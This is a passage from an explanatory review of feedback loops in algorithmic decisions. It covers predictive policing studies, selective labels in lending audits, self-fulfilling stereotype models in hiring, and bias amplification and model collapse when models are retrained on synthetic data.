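PredPol replied, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This limits what the simulation shows about PredPol's actual customers, but PredPol also concedes that the choice of crime matters. Critics objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

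In a newer study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with hot spots policing, the method it was meant to replace. In hot spots policing, analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the densest areas. The team simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with PredPol and with two hot spot maps, one based on the past month of crimes and the other on a year or more. They used real crime records and assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there, so one officer would find half the crimes and three would find 88 percent.

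The simulation had eight settings. It used either 40 or 400 officers, the data covered either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and the records included either detected crimes alone or also a random 40 percent of crimes that residents reported. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of patrols, and in six when measured by patrols relative to crime.

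But PredPol's gaps grew over the 300 days in more of the eight settings than the one-month map's gaps did, and in at least as many as the longer map's did. The table shows the number of settings in which each gap grew.

| Gap | PredPol | One-month map | Longer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Black and white neighbourhoods, patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
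| Black and white neighbourhoods, share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In six settings, inequality among neighbourhoods changed most slowly with the longer map. This fits the urn model, in which a longer memory slows the loop. But the longer map also had the largest average racial gap in most settings, so the slower change did not make it fair.

PredPol's patrols also shifted in different directions, towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used aggravated assaults and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Wherever a racial gap shrank, patrols were moving towards the group that had started with fewer patrols. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the gap might have reopened in the other direction if the simulation had run longer. That is possible, but the trends can't show how much of the change the feedback loop caused, because real crime patterns also changed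 during the 300 days and every setting included the feedback.

Semsar and colleagues also treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes and assumed that residents everywhere were equally likely to report one. The second assumption matters because differences in reporting can create a disparity even when patrols don't contribute to it. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which software trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the true crime rate.

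### A randomized trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the best field evidence. From November 2011 to January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps marking 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, where burglary, car theft and theft from cars were predicted. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which had done so.

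| Division | Black or Latino share of arrests: analyst days | Algorithm days | Arrests in target areas: analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% | 80.0% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% | 72.4% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 96.1% | 97.3% | 102 | 208 |

The shares count only Black, Latino and white people, and the North Hollywood figures are adjusted for fewer algorithm days. Across the three divisions, the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (*p* = 0.70). Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in Foothill and did not change significantly elsewhere.

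The racial comparison inside the target areas is based on few arrests. In Southwest's target areas, 70 percent of the people arrested on analyst days were Black, compared with 76 percent on algorithm days. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

The trial tested whether switching from an analyst to an algorithm changes who gets arrested that day. It did not test for a feedback loop. The two methods alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion of the crime records by patrols on algorithm days would also have affected analyst days. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether arrests were already biased under both methods, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest. They are less optimistic about software that uses arrests or discretionary offences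 as input.

The same experiments suggest that patrols may deter crime, which would counteract the loop by reducing the number of records from the places police visit most. At the average level of patrolling, reported crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Neither the urn model nor the Baltimore simulation includes deterrence.

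The Markup (2021), a news organization, notes that PredPol's founders carried out the Los Angeles arrest study. The Markup also analysed predictions that PredPol had issued to police. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) summarizes the finding as disproportionate targeting of Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This is evidence of a disparity in the predictions police received, but it doesn't show that earlier predictions caused the disparity.

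### Selective labels in lending and hiring

A mistaken prediction in policing can produce records that seem to confirm it. When a lender or employer mistakenly rejects someone, there is no record of whether that person would have repaid the loan or done the job well. Researchers call the problem of these missing outcomes "selective labels".

As a result, only some prediction errors get corrected. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80 percent. Its model predicts 90 percent for one group of applicants, who repay 70 percent of the time. The lender approves them, sees the defaults and lowers the prediction. For another group, the model predicts 70 percent, but they would actually repay 90 percent of the time. The lender rejects them all, so it never sees the repayments that would lead it to raise the prediction.

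The hiring tool that Bommasani and colleagues studied has a similar gap in its data. Its models learned from each client's current employees, so applicants who would have done well but were not hired could not serve as examples of success.

A system sometimes gets the missing data by chance. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of the model loop, a recommender system quickly learned the preferences of the group to which it recommended a video most often. Its predictions for the other group stayed poor for much longer, but eventually improved because random errors in the data led it to recommend the video to a few members of that group.

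Lenders have long tried to make up for the missing data by guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested such guesses in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, using data from a lender that had approved some loans at random and so had a representative sample of all applicants. The guesses improved predictions only modestly. One difficulty is that a model trained on accepted applicants can repeat its own errors when it labels the rejected ones. Loan officers may also act on information that the model lacks, such as a court judgment, so accepted and rejected applicants who look alike in the data may still differ.

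Estimating more accurately how well a model would perform on all applicants helped more. Using these estimates to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8 percent. But the study measured accuracy and profit, so it doesn't show whether either approach narrows gaps between groups.

### Audits with missing outcomes

Selective labels can also make an unfair lender look fair. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants from group A, of whom 72 repay, and 40 of 100 from group B, of whom 36 repay. Approved borrowers in both groups repay 90 percent of the time, but nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 72 to 92 percent in group A and from 36 to 96 percent in group B, where the range is wider because the lender rejected more people.

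One common fairness test, equality of opportunity, asks whether people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that this test is useless if the lender applies it only to people whose repayment it has observed. All of those people got loans, so the figure for both groups is 100 percent and the lender always passes. In the example, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, the true figures would be 78 percent for group A and 38 percent for group B.

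An auditor or regulator can sometimes show, without guessing the missing outcomes, that a lender could use a better decision rule. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider every combination of outcomes that the rejected applicants might have had. They can sometimes construct a rule that would be more accurate for both groups in every case, without widening the gap in approval rates. They have not yet published an application to real data.

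Valdrighi and colleagues tested how much the missing outcomes matter over time. In their simulated lending market, a borrower's credit score rises by one point after repayment, falls by one after default and stays the same after a rejection. The researchers measured the gap between two groups in the approval rate of people who would repay. Three methods designed to limit unfairness checked for it only among approved borrowers, and they left average gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. A method that ignored fairness left a gap of 0.38, so the checks achieved very little.

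The researchers' own method predicts the missing outcomes and gives more weight to past borrowers who resemble the people it now rejects. It also approves some riskier applicants, which keeps the accepted and rejected groups from becoming too different. It reduced the gap to 0.03, but the simulated lender's gain was about 60 percent smaller than under the method that did not account for fairness. The lender started with 1,000 units of money and averaged 1,246 over the run, compared with 1,625 under the other method.

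The benefit was smaller in a simulation based on a Brazilian school exam. The decision-maker chose students for a preparatory course and saw exam results only for those students. The gap between groups in the chance of passing averaged 0.12 with the new method and 0.14 to 0.18 with methods that lacked results for the students who weren't chosen. Even a method with access to every student's result left a gap of 0.12, because students' starting qualifications affected their later results more than the selection decisions did.

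## Decisions that change the people they judge

In the lending examples, some rejected applicants would have repaid, and the lender's decision didn't change that. But decisions can also change what people are able to do. Someone who expects employers to turn her away has little reason to pay for training, and if she doesn't train, employers are right to think she is unqualified.

### A belief that makes itself true

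The economists Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that such expectations can keep two identical groups unequal. A simplified version of their model needs only a pass-or-fail test. Qualified workers always pass it, and unqualified workers pass half the time. An employer loses twice as much from an unqualified hire as it gains from a qualified one, so it hires people who pass only if at least two thirds of them are likely to be qualified. If a fraction *π* of a group has trained, the qualified share of those who pass is

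*π* / [*π* + (1 − *π*)/2] = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

which reaches two thirds when half the group has trained.

Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. A job is worth 1 to them. If employers hire everyone who passes, a trained worker is sure of a job and an untrained one has a 50 percent chance, so training is worth 0.5. Training costs 0.4 for 60 percent of workers and 0.8 for the rest.

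Suppose employers expect most of group A to have trained. They hire the people who pass, so the 60 percent with lower training costs choose to train. Three quarters of those who pass are then qualified, which gives employers good reason to keep hiring them. Suppose employers expect nobody in group B to have trained. They hire nobody from B, so training is worthless to its members and none of them train. Employers end up hiring 80 percent of A and none of B, although the groups started with the same abilities and costs.

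Both beliefs are equilibria that survive small disturbances. If employers expect at least half of a group to have trained, 60 percent of it trains; otherwise, nobody does. A slight improvement in employers' opinion of group B would therefore not last.

In Coate and Loury's full model, employers see a graded test result and set a stricter standard for the group they distrust, so some of its members may still train and get the better jobs. Coate and Loury also show that employers and workers would both gain if the group moved to the more favourable equilibrium. But no single employer can cause that move, because workers choose their training without knowing which employer they will meet. A screening company that serves many employers, as pymetrics did, might have more influence.

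This problem is harder to detect than the missing data caused by selective labels. With selective labels, a lender can discover its mistake by approving a few people it would normally reject. But an employer that tried out a few members of group B would find that none of them was qualified, and a model trained on the results would correctly learn that group predicts qualification. Coate and Loury point out that it would be a mistake to then blame the group's inherent limitations. This mistake is easy to make. Hussak and Cimpian's participants also tended to explain the Blarks' wealth by inherent traits.

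### Equal standards and equal hiring rates

One remedy is to make employers hire everyone who passes, whatever their group. In the example, training would then be worth 0.5 to members of B, and 60 percent of them would train. The rule could later end, because employers would by then want to hire members of B who pass. Coate and Loury set this policy aside because a regulator can rarely see everything an employer based a decision on. Their objection is weaker when the decision comes from a program whose inputs and cut-off an auditor can inspect.

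They instead studied affirmative action that requires employers to give both groups the better jobs at the same rate. This is certain to remove the negative belief under some conditions, but the belief can survive under others. Roughly, the policy is certain to work if the test is a poor indicator of who has trained, or if training is a bad investment for the average worker even when employers reward it as much as they can.

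In the simplified example, employers that hire 80 percent of A must now hire 80 percent of B. If they still expect B to be untrained, they can comply by hiring the half who pass by luck and 60 percent of those who fail. An untrained member of B then has an 80 percent chance of a job. Training would raise this to 100 percent, a gain of 0.2 for a cost of at least 0.4, so nobody in B trains. Members of B have jobs, but employers' low opinion of their skills remains accurate, and they lose those jobs if the requirement ends.

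Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. In some versions of their model, fewer members of the group train than before the policy. The result depends on B being a small minority, less than a ninth of the workers in the example. Otherwise, employers would lose less by hiring fewer people from A. The result also depends on how strict the policy is. If employers in the example had to hire only half of B, they would hire the people who pass, training would be worth 0.5, and 60 percent would train.

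Paying workers a bonus for getting the better job usually avoids the trap, because it makes training more valuable whatever standard employers set. A subsidy to employers can backfire because it encourages them to lower the standard. But a bonus doesn't help a group that employers never hire, such as B in the example.

### Retraining on people who respond

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extended the idea to machine learning. Coate and Loury had assumed that the test works equally well for both groups. Liu and her co-authors let the visible signs of qualification differ between groups, and they let an institution retrain its model each round to maximize its own gain. The share of a group that trains is

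*G*(*w* × [P(accepted | qualified) − P(accepted | unqualified)])

where *w* is the value of being accepted and *G*(*c*) is the share of people whose training costs less than *c*. In the hiring example, the difference in brackets was 1 − 0.5. A model that accepts everyone therefore gives people no more reason to train than one that rejects everyone.

An article from Microsoft Research illustrates the process with a university that admits students by SAT score. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other. A cut-off of 1400 shuts out some qualified members of the first group, so fewer of its members work to become qualified. The next year, fewer qualified people score between 1200 and 1500, and the university raises its cut-off to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

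An example with invented figures shows how large the gap can become. Groups A and B are the same size, and scores run from 0 to 100. In A, qualified people score evenly between 50 and 100 and unqualified people between 0 and 50. In B, the dividing line is 70 instead of 50. Acceptance is worth 0.5, and training costs range evenly from 0 to 1. The institution uses one cut-off for everyone, and it gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one.

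| Cut-off | A: share that trains | B: share that trains | A: share accepted | B: share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 36% | 50% | 54% |
| 70 | 30% | 50% | 18% | 50% |

If 35 percent of A and 45 percent of B are qualified at the start, the most profitable cut-off is 70. Once people respond to it, 30 percent of A and 50 percent of B are qualified, so retraining has doubled the gap. Every later round of retraining produces the same cut-off and preserves the gap. If both groups start at 45 percent, the most profitable cut-off is 50, and a 14-point gap opens between them. A cut-off of about 58 would lead 42 percent of each group to train, but a small disturbance would send the process to one of the two unequal outcomes.

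Selection rates can hide the problem. With a cut-off of 50, the institution accepts members of B slightly more often than members of A, so the four-fifths rule would raise no concern for B. But fewer members of B train, because the low cut-off lets in many who haven't trained.

Liu and colleagues prove that retraining removes the gap if a single rule can identify qualified people perfectly in every group and training costs are distributed the same way across groups. Separate rules for each group also remove it if each rule is perfect for its own group. In another version of the model, the gap keeps reversing if the institution loses more by accepting an unqualified person than it gains by accepting a qualified one. The institution adopts the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified people, that group then trains more, and the institution switches to the rule that suits the other group.

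With most real data, no decision rule is perfect, even within one group. A group can then get stuck at a low level of training, as in Coate and Loury's model, and separate rules for each group may keep it there when a shared rule would have raised it. Liu and colleagues simulated this using the distributions of 301,536 US credit scores. In one simulation, separate rules raised the qualified share among white and Asian people and lowered it among Black and Hispanic people, by less than 3 percentage points for each group. With other assumptions about training costs, the effects were much larger. Because the researchers chose these costs, the simulations can't show which outcome is likely in real lending.

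Their model also assumes that people know how the rule treats their group and can become qualified if they choose. Automated hiring often fails the first condition. An applicant who plays a screening company's online games has little idea how to score well with a particular employer's model, so the model may not give anyone much reason to train.

### Chance and networks

Gaps between groups can also arise even when expectations, tests and costs are the same for both. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two equally large groups in which each person is either a high type, with good prospects, or a low type. A college admits high types first and fills any remaining places with low types, treating both groups alike. Each person admitted has a probability *p* of being a high type in the next generation. People who are not admitted have a much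 smaller chance, or none.

If the college has places for 30 percent of the population and *p* is 0.9, both groups tend towards 27 percent high types. Their shares still differ by chance from time to time, especially when there are few people and few places. With about ten people in each group and places for 10 percent of them, nearly all the high types may at some point belong to one group.

These gaps close again, but the speed depends on how reliably college secures a person's prospects. If *α* is the share of the population that the college admits, the model's equations imply that each generation near parity keeps, on average, the following fraction of the previous gap:

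*p*(1 − *α*) / (1 − *αp*)

With the figures above, this is 0.86, so a gap halves in about five generations. If *p* is 0.99 instead of 0.9, halving takes about 48 generations. A fair admissions rule could therefore preserve the effects of past discrimination for centuries.

Pokharel and colleagues then added a network advantage. Rejected members of whichever group has more high types get a slightly better chance of success, perhaps because they know more people who can help them find work. With an advantage of 3 percentage points, the equations settle at about 35 percent high types in the leading group and 20 percent in the other. With 15 points, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places. A more detailed simulation, with a continuous scale of ability and 500 people in each group, also produced lasting gaps. Adding college places narrowed the gaps but did not close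 them.

The permanence comes partly from assuming that a group that leads by even one person gets the whole network advantage and the other group gets none. If the advantage instead grew in proportion to the lead, small gaps would close unless the effect was strong enough. With the same figures, a ten-point lead would have to improve rejected members' chances by about 2 points to sustain itself. This is the same kind of threshold as *g* = 1 in the simple loop described earlier.

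### A stereotype that outlasts its cause

Another experiment began with a real difference between groups and then removed it. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained artificial agents to gather wood or stone and sell it. Each agent was good at some tasks and bad at others. To make a sale, an agent had to bring the resource that a buyer expected from it. The buyer was also a learning program, and it saw only the agent's 16-digit identity code.

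When the codes were random, the buyer learned each agent's skill and predicted it correctly 95 percent of the time. The researchers then made three of the digits indicate a group. In one group, skilled woodcutters outnumbered skilled miners two to one, and in another the ratio was reversed. The buyer could still have learned every agent's skill, but it learned the group pattern first. Miners in the group with more woodcutters could sell wood more easily than stone, so they increasingly brought wood, which strengthened the buyer's expectation. The effect was greater in larger populations, where learning about individuals took longer.

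Next, the researchers replaced the agents, a fifth at a time, with new ones whose skills were unrelated to their group. The stereotyped behaviour grew stronger. After replacing all the agents, they replaced the buyer with an untrained one, and it learned the same stereotype from the agents' behaviour. The agents as a whole earned less than before. But the researchers never replaced the agents and the buyer at the same time, so newcomers always had an existing convention to learn from.

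They also had 447 people play the agent or the buyer against behaviour recorded from the artificial agents. Both roles produced similar results. People whose buyer expected the wrong resource became less likely to bring the one they were good at gathering, and people playing the buyer judged agents by their group's colour. Scores for system justification and social dominance orientation did not meaningfully predict these choices. This supports Hussak and Cimpian's view that people can maintain a stereotype without a motive to defend the social order.

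The experiment is better evidence about stereotypes than about inequality between groups. Wood and stone sold for the same price, so neither group was assigned the worse trade. Agents whose skills were unusual for their group lost out.

### Evidence from people at work

Psychologists have observed self-fulfilling expectations in the laboratory. Gelpí and colleagues describe an experiment by Skrypnek and Snyder in which male students each divided tasks with a woman they could not see. Students who believed their partner was a man gave her more stereotypically masculine tasks, and these women later chose more masculine tasks for themselves.

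The best field evidence comes from French supermarkets. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016) studied new cashiers in 34 stores (National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance*, 2017). The cashiers worked under different managers on different days, on nearly random schedules. The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words or pictures. On days with more biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work and scanned items more slowly. Other cashiers showed no such change.

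Averaged over all days, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, but under unbiased managers the minority cashiers performed better. A model trained on the average records would therefore rate the two groups equally and underrate the minority cashiers.

This is strong evidence that treatment affects performance, but the mechanism differs from Coate and Loury's. Glover and colleagues attribute the decline to biased managers interacting less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. This explanation does not require the cashiers to expect a lower return on training, and the study measured daily work rather than decisions about education.

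There seems to be no comparable field study of people whom an algorithm has rejected. Researchers have not shown that such people train less, or that their decisions make a later model's training data more unequal. A pre-analysis plan, *Reducing perceptions of discrimination*, describes a randomized experiment on how different ways of assigning jobs affect workers' effort, retention and willingness to work in future, but it does not report results.

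Records like those from pymetrics could provide a partial test. Researchers could compare applicants just above and just below the tool's cut-off score, who should otherwise be similar. If those just below it later applied for fewer jobs, the rejection would probably be the cause. To find out whether they also did less to build their skills, researchers would need to follow their education and work outside the hiring system.

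## Model output that returns as training data

In the loops described so far, a model's decisions change what people do or which events they record. A model's output can also return to a training set directly. People post machine-written articles and machine-labelled photographs online, and developers collect those pages to train new models. Researchers use the term "synthetic data" for text, images or labels produced by one model and used to train another.

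### A simple illustration

An invented example shows what it takes for a bias to grow this way. Let *b*(*t*) be the share of photographs of cooks in round *t* of the training data whose label is "woman". Labels written by people always give the original share, *b*₀. A fraction *α* of each round's data is synthetic, and each model uses the label *k* times as often as its training data did. The next round's share is then

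*b*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *α*)*b*₀ + *αkb*(*t*)

where *kb*(*t*), the share of the model's own labels that are "woman", can't go above 1. The table starts from *b*₀ = 0.6.

| Synthetic share (*α*) | Final share if *k* = 1.1 | Final share if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.615 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.96, after seven rounds | 0.6 |

If *αk* is below 1, the share approaches (1 − *α*)*b*₀/(1 − *αk*), unless the model starts labelling every cook "woman" first. In that case the share stops at (1 − *α*)*b*₀ + *α*, which is 0.96 in the last row. It stays below 1 because 40 percent of the human labels are not "woman". In the simple loop described earlier, *g* is *αk*. If models don't exaggerate, the share stays at 0.6. A slight exaggeration changes it little unless most of the data are synthetic, because fresh human labels pull it back towards 0.6 in every round.

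*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent estimate of *α* for text on the web. The researchers ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from a public web archive and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and the figure had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The figure was 11.6 percent on the sites with the most important incoming links and 27.5 percent on the least connected sites. With *α* at 0.24, the share in the illustration would settle at 0.62. But the web's share is only a rough guide to a model's training data, because developers filter what they collect and add synthetic text, and because the 24 percent includes pages that AI only edited.

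### Models that keep the proportions they learned

Whether *k* stays near 1 depends partly on how a model turns uncertainty into an answer. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose the training data label twice as many of them nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every new photograph "nurse", much as the 0.5 cut-off shut out group B in the hiring example. If the model instead answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, its labels keep the original proportion, and adding them to the training data doesn't shift that proportion.

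Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's output differs from the bias in its training data by at most a small amount *δ*, whatever labels the data contain. They prove that if *δ* doesn't grow with the dataset, the bias of every later model stays within *δ*/(1 − *α*) of the bias in the original human data, where *α* is the synthetic share of the new data. The limit is 2*δ* if half of the new data are synthetic and 5*δ* if 80 percent are.

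The formula comes from averaging the bias of the human and synthetic data. Suppose each model adds *δ* to the bias of its training data, and the bias of that data settles at *e* above that of the human labels. The synthetic part has an excess of *e* + *δ* and the human part has none, so *e* = *α*(*e* + *δ*), which gives *e* = *αδ*/(1 − *α*). The model adds another *δ*, so its output has an excess of *δ*/(1 − *α*).

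In their experiments, the size of *δ* mattered a great deal. One image classifier was trained on small pictures, half of them of dogs, and was close to calibrated from the start. After 90 rounds in which it supplied 80 percent of the new labels, it labeled pictures "dog" only about 0.8 percentage points more often.

A second test used the photographs in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification. For activities where 60 to 80 percent of the people in the dataset were women (about 70 percent overall), the first model labelled 90 percent of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when models supplied 80 percent of the new labels and 95 percent when they supplied half. Activities dominated by men shifted towards men. Feedback therefore added 5 to 7 percentage points to the 20-point exaggeration that ordinary training had already produced. With *δ* this large, the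 theoretical limit is above 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee.

The third test compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2. Sampling draws words roughly in proportion to the model's probabilities, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. But beam search produced less toxic text than the human data contained, and feedback lowered the toxic share further, from 14.5 to 11.5 percent.

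Training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorized its data, stabilized beam search. A model that fits every example, including the odd ones, tends to reproduce their proportions too. The final count of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text. Calibration of any kind only preserves the original proportions, so a bias in the human data remains.

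### Chains of models and vanishing groups

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) studied chains of up to 40 models and measured the effects on different groups. In some chains, each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels, and in others, image generators also learned from images made by earlier generators. The data were images of handwritten digits and house numbers, coloured to mark two artificial groups, and two collections of faces.

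When each model passed only labels to the next, accuracy on the digits and house numbers fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations. On the house numbers, the gaps between groups in error rates and in how often they got the favourable label each grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chains of generators broke down faster, and their pictures became useless for training classifiers after about 15 generations for digits, 5 for house numbers and 1 to 5 for faces. In one of the face collections, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated pictures.

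Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a language model trained only on its own output ends up producing a single outcome, and repeated training that mixes in human data is safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. Rare cases disappear first, and *Position* (2026), a paper on communities with little training data, argues that collapse therefore threatens those communities in particular.

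Chance can remove a group even if models don't exaggerate on average. In the simplest all-synthetic loop, each generation is a random sample of the one before, and a group that falls to zero can't come back. A group that starts at 10 percent has a 90 percent chance of eventually vanishing. But with 1,000 examples per generation, one group or the other takes about 650 generations on average to disappear, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a collapse within 15 generations, and the models' own errors probably caused most of it.

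It was also hard to predict which group would lose out. The generated digits drifted towards a shape like an 8, which happened to be in the favourable class, and both colours remained about equally common. With the house numbers, the majority group in the favourable class came to dominate.

An auditor might not notice any of this. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier in the label-only chains against its predecessor's labels, it looked almost perfectly accurate and showed no gap in error rates. The decline appeared only when they tested against the original data, which a developer who has just collected a new dataset from the web may not have.

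Wyllie and colleagues also simulated a remedy based on algorithmic reparation. Davis, Williams and Yang, who proposed the idea in 2021, argued that models should help redress past discrimination, even if that means treating groups unequally or not using a model at all. The simulation reduced this idea to a sampling rule. For each small batch of training data, the program draws 25 or 33 percent more examples than it needs. It then tries to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label, and makes up any shortfall at random.

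In the label-only chains, the rule narrowed the gaps between groups for digits, house numbers and one face collection. It failed for the other face collection because the first generator produced too few usable faces of any race but white. For digits, the gap in favourable labels kept shrinking after generation 15 while the gap in error rates grew. These two results conflict because error rates are measured against the original labels, and the rule is designed to depart from those labels.

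Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that these chains are a worst case, because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models. When half the data came from humans, the decline was much slower and the sampling rule had less to improve.

### Retraining a language model on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias in a language model builds up in the same way. They first trained a model with 0.5 billion adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, on 27,752 short human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained it on them.

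The team then gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the percentage of women the model classified correctly from the percentage of men. The equal-opportunity gap summarizes the size of these differences across all 28 professions, regardless of which sex they favour.

The experiment had four settings, which combined two ways of generating biographies with two ways of training. The model either continued the opening words of a real biography or wrote a whole one based on three examples. Training either continued with the same model or restarted each round from an earlier version. A control group of models trained only on biographies written by humans.

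| Round | Continued texts, same model | Whole texts, same model | Continued texts, restarted | Whole texts, restarted | Human texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 | – |

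In the first round, the gap widened in all four synthetic settings and narrowed slightly with human text. This is the study's best evidence that synthetic data made the bias worse. There is less evidence that the bias compounds. After the first round, the gap widened further in two of the synthetic settings, ended about the same size in another and narrowed in the remaining one.

The gap fell back in the setting where the model deteriorated most. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped from 42.1 to 24.6 percent, about the level of guessing, and it identified fewer professions correctly. A model that is nearly guessing makes similar numbers of mistakes about men and women, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement.

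Proskurina and colleagues emphasize that bias grew before general ability declined, and MMLU scores had barely moved after the first round. But the later decline seems to have come mostly from repeated training on a narrow set of texts rather than from synthetic text. In the control, the score fell to 34.6 percent after four further rounds of training on human-written biographies, compared with 33.8 percent at the same point for the model trained on synthetic continuations of real biographies.

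In some professions, the accuracy gap between men and women widened in line with stereotypes. In the first setting, the model was 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female nurses at the start and 43 points less accurate at the end. The gap against female attorneys, whom it mistook for paralegals, grew from 21 points to 49. Other results look like noise. For people who worked as models, a 21-point gap in favour of women in round four became a 24-point gap in favour of men in round five.

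Two other tests of stereotyping gave conflicting results. On one, the bias score doubled in the first setting, from 0.51 to 1.02. The other, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a similar sentence without the stereotype. That share rose from 57.8 percent to 61.3 percent and then fell to 55.6 percent, which shows no clear trend, although Proskurina and colleagues describe it as generally increasing.

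### A level that a model returns to

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found that bias can also shrink. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse" and had it write five new ones from each. They repeated this with each new generation, and the third contained 6,250 instructions. The three starting sets contained different proportions of jobs that people associate with one sex.

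| Starting bias | Similarity measure: start | Third generation | Word measure: start | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

The similarity measure is the share of instructions whose numerical representation is much closer to one sex's typical jobs than to the other's. It rose in the low-bias set and fell in the medium- and high-bias sets, and Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has a natural level of about 0.11 to 0.13. However, the high-bias set was still well above that level after three generations. The word measure, which counts stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, is weaker evidence for a natural level because it rose in both the low- and medium-bias sets.

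This doesn't contradict the biography experiment, because nobody retrained Gemma. An unchanged model shifts its input towards its own tendencies, so the bias should settle at some kind of equilibrium. In the illustration, *k* would then be above 1 when the bias is low and below 1 when it is high. If developers train a new model on the output, those tendencies can change, and the equilibrium level may change with them.

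Kattamuri and colleagues also added a gender-swapped version of each gendered instruction, so that "male nurse" appeared alongside "female nurse". They trained a simple classifier to predict which sex an instruction suggested and measured the difference between its probabilities for male and female. On average, the difference fell from 0.207 to 0.018. It fell by 99 percent for the low-bias set but only 32 percent for the high-bias set, and the similarity measure didn't improve.

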